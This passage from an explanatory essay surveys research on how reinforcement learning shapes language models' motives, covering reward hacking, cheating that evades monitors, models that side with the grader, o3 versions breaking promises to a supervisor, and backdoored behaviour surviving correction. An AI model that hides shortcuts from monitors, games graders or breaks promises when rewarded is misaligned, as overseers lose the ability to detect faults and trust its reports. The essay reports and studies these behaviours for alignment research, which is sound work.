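Biologists' equations help to explain this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a more general form of the identity that geneticists use to measure selection, to reinforcement learning. In simplified form, if a share p of a model's attempts have some trait, then in one small step of training

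$$\Delta p \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}(R, z) = p\,(\bar{R}_z - \bar{R})$$

Here z is 1 for attempts with the trait and 0 for the rest, R̄ is the average reward for all attempts, and R̄_z is the average for attempts with the trait. A trait spreads if attempts with it receive more reward than average, whether or not the developers meant to reward it.

Suppose that a shortcut earns 1 point, that honest work earns 0.6, and that a penalty of 0.5 applies only when the model mentions the shortcut. With some invented shares, the average reward is 0.6:

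| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Reward | Share × (reward − average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 50% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 40% | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10% | 1.0 | +0.04 |

Unmentioned shortcuts gain exactly what mentioned ones lose, and honest work doesn't change. If the penalty applied to every shortcut, both kinds would earn 0.5, the average would drop to 0.55, and training would begin to favour honest work.

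*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests the equation in a toy model in which reward depends only on the quality of an action. A second trait earned no reward itself, but became more common when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. If none of the available actions had the trait, training couldn't change how common it was. Pope made a similar point about ancestral humans. Selection couldn't favour a concept of fitness because they didn't have one. Similarly, developers can't reward a model for acting on a good motive if it never does so.

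Applying the penalty to every shortcut is harder in practice than in an example, because developers must first detect each one. They often use a second program to monitor the model's work. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works early in training may therefore no longer work by the end.

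When the monitor detects cheating, Hu and colleagues instead let the resulting update change only one designated set of the model's parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, presumably because the model stored detected and undetected cheating in the same parameters. The models still learned the intended task. The researchers tried this only on small models with simple monitors, so nobody knows yet whether it would work on a large one.

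### Working for the grader

A language model that knows how developers train AI can try to work out what the grader will reward, a proxy that the mouse in the maze could not adopt. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, often an automated program. Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its beliefs about the grader determine what it does.

Reward-seeking differs from cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an AI that steered a boat in circles in a racing game because that scored points. It cheated without having any concept of reward. Another model might see how to fake a test result but decide against it because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward but not cheating, so training that penalises only cheating would not change its motive.

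A model that seeks reward and one that pursues its developers' goals behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the developers or users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy switches to the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might infer from such instructions that it was being tested.

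They applied this method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's leadership.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives how often each copy broke its promise. The last column divides the odds of a broken promise in the first case by the odds in the second:

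| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The two copies started out as the same model and differed only in what their documents had told them about the grader and the leadership. A developer who had only the late version would see it break 87% of its promises before a correction and 9% afterwards, which would look like an excellent repair. But if training merely convinces a reward-seeker that honesty is rewarded, the model will be honest for as long as it believes that.

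Wider training, which worked well for the coin, may not help either. Placing coins at random made the habit of running right score badly. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well wherever it is graded, so training can't penalise it. In the terms used earlier for human desires, this model has internalised its outer objective, so even an outer optimizer that perfectly repaired every failed proxy could produce a reward-seeker.

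The o3 results may not generalise far. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others. To check their method, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please one particular party. It worked for the models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the way they trained that model, and they may be right.

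*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 may have had much less of this training than o3, but that is a guess. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seemed to come from its initial training and fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning, and warned against assuming that this holds for other models. Reinforcement learning may shape models' motives much more strongly at some developers than at others.

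The clearest increases came in models that had already learned to cheat. On one coding choice, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. In Kimi K2.5, learning to cheat raised the average shift from 2 points to 15.

### More training and more varied training

The correction argument favors more training because it gives the outer optimizer more chances to find a fault. But the kind of training may matter more than the amount. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and others, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

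The reason is that a general habit gets more practice. Suppose a model can do well on a task either by using a trick specific to that kind of task or by working out what the grader wants. Each success raises the odds of the habit behind it by 1%, and over 1,000 tasks each habit is reinforced whenever it applies. If there is only one kind of task, both habits grow by the same factor, so a rare one stays rare. With ten kinds of task, each trick applies to only 100 tasks and grows by a factor of

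$$1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$$

while the habit of pleasing the grader applies to all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000. Even if it started out 1,000 times rarer than each trick, it ends up about eight times as common.

Real training is messier than this, and it could favour a good motive in the same way, since a model that really wants to help users can also apply that motive to every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour any single goal that applies in all contexts. It adds that a model pursuing reward only as a means to a further goal would need extra reasoning that training never uses, and that this reasoning might fade. So varied training favours general motives, but which one the model ends up with depends on what it starts with and what the grader rewards.

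OpenAI has tried to give good motives an advantage. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training without this addition, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking that used different subjects and grading methods. Even when the added training covered only conversations about health, the model improved on tests unrelated to health.

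This is much better generalisation than in Anthropic's 2025 study, where safety training in chat didn't fully carry over to agentic tasks. It is also some evidence against the worry that models only learn what one grader rewards. But it can't rule out that a model has learned to recognise what alignment tests in general reward, because such a model would also improve on most of them.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the improvement by training the model to give bad medical advice. The model resisted this training better than a comparison model did, especially on tests unrelated to health. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the researchers can't yet say how much of the resistance came from the beneficial traits and how much from reinforcement learning in general. If reinforcement learning in general makes a model's character harder to change, it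 will also make a bad character harder to correct.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with public tools and data. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 steps of training, but much weaker results with two other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

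### When a correction reaches the goal

Puria (2026, *Puria's Shortform*) recommends asking whether any given change in training targets a model's actions or its motivations. In the simplest successful cases, the agent couldn't satisfy the training by changing its actions alone. For example, the mouse whose cheese moved around could score well in every maze only by going to the cheese. Developers have the best chance of repairing a goal when the old goal leads to visibly worse results in training and the model can't tell in advance which results they will check.

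Correction failed in Hubinger's and Anthropic's experiments because the training didn't cover the situations in which the models behaved badly. If a model behaves badly only after a trigger or only in agentic tasks, correcting it in other situations may not change that behaviour, and more of the same training won't help. Developers can often fix the fault once they know where it appears, but finding it is harder because they have no obvious reason to keep looking once a model has passed all its tests.

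Corrections hide a fault when the model can remove the evidence more easily than it can change its behaviour. A model penalised only for the shortcuts it mentions can keep using them and stop mentioning them. The same can happen when a monitor catches only clumsy cheating, or when the model can recognise the grader. In these cases the outer optimizer is still running, and extra training steps may make the fault harder to find.

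GPT-4o's recovery after 200 harmless examples is harder to classify. The correction was quick and complete on the tests, but these used only 44 prompts, and the model may have retained the malicious character without showing it. Researchers could check by exposing the corrected model to a few examples of bad advice and measuring whether the character returned much faster than it appeared in a model that had never been misaligned. If it did, the harmless examples would have suppressed the character without removing what the model had learned.
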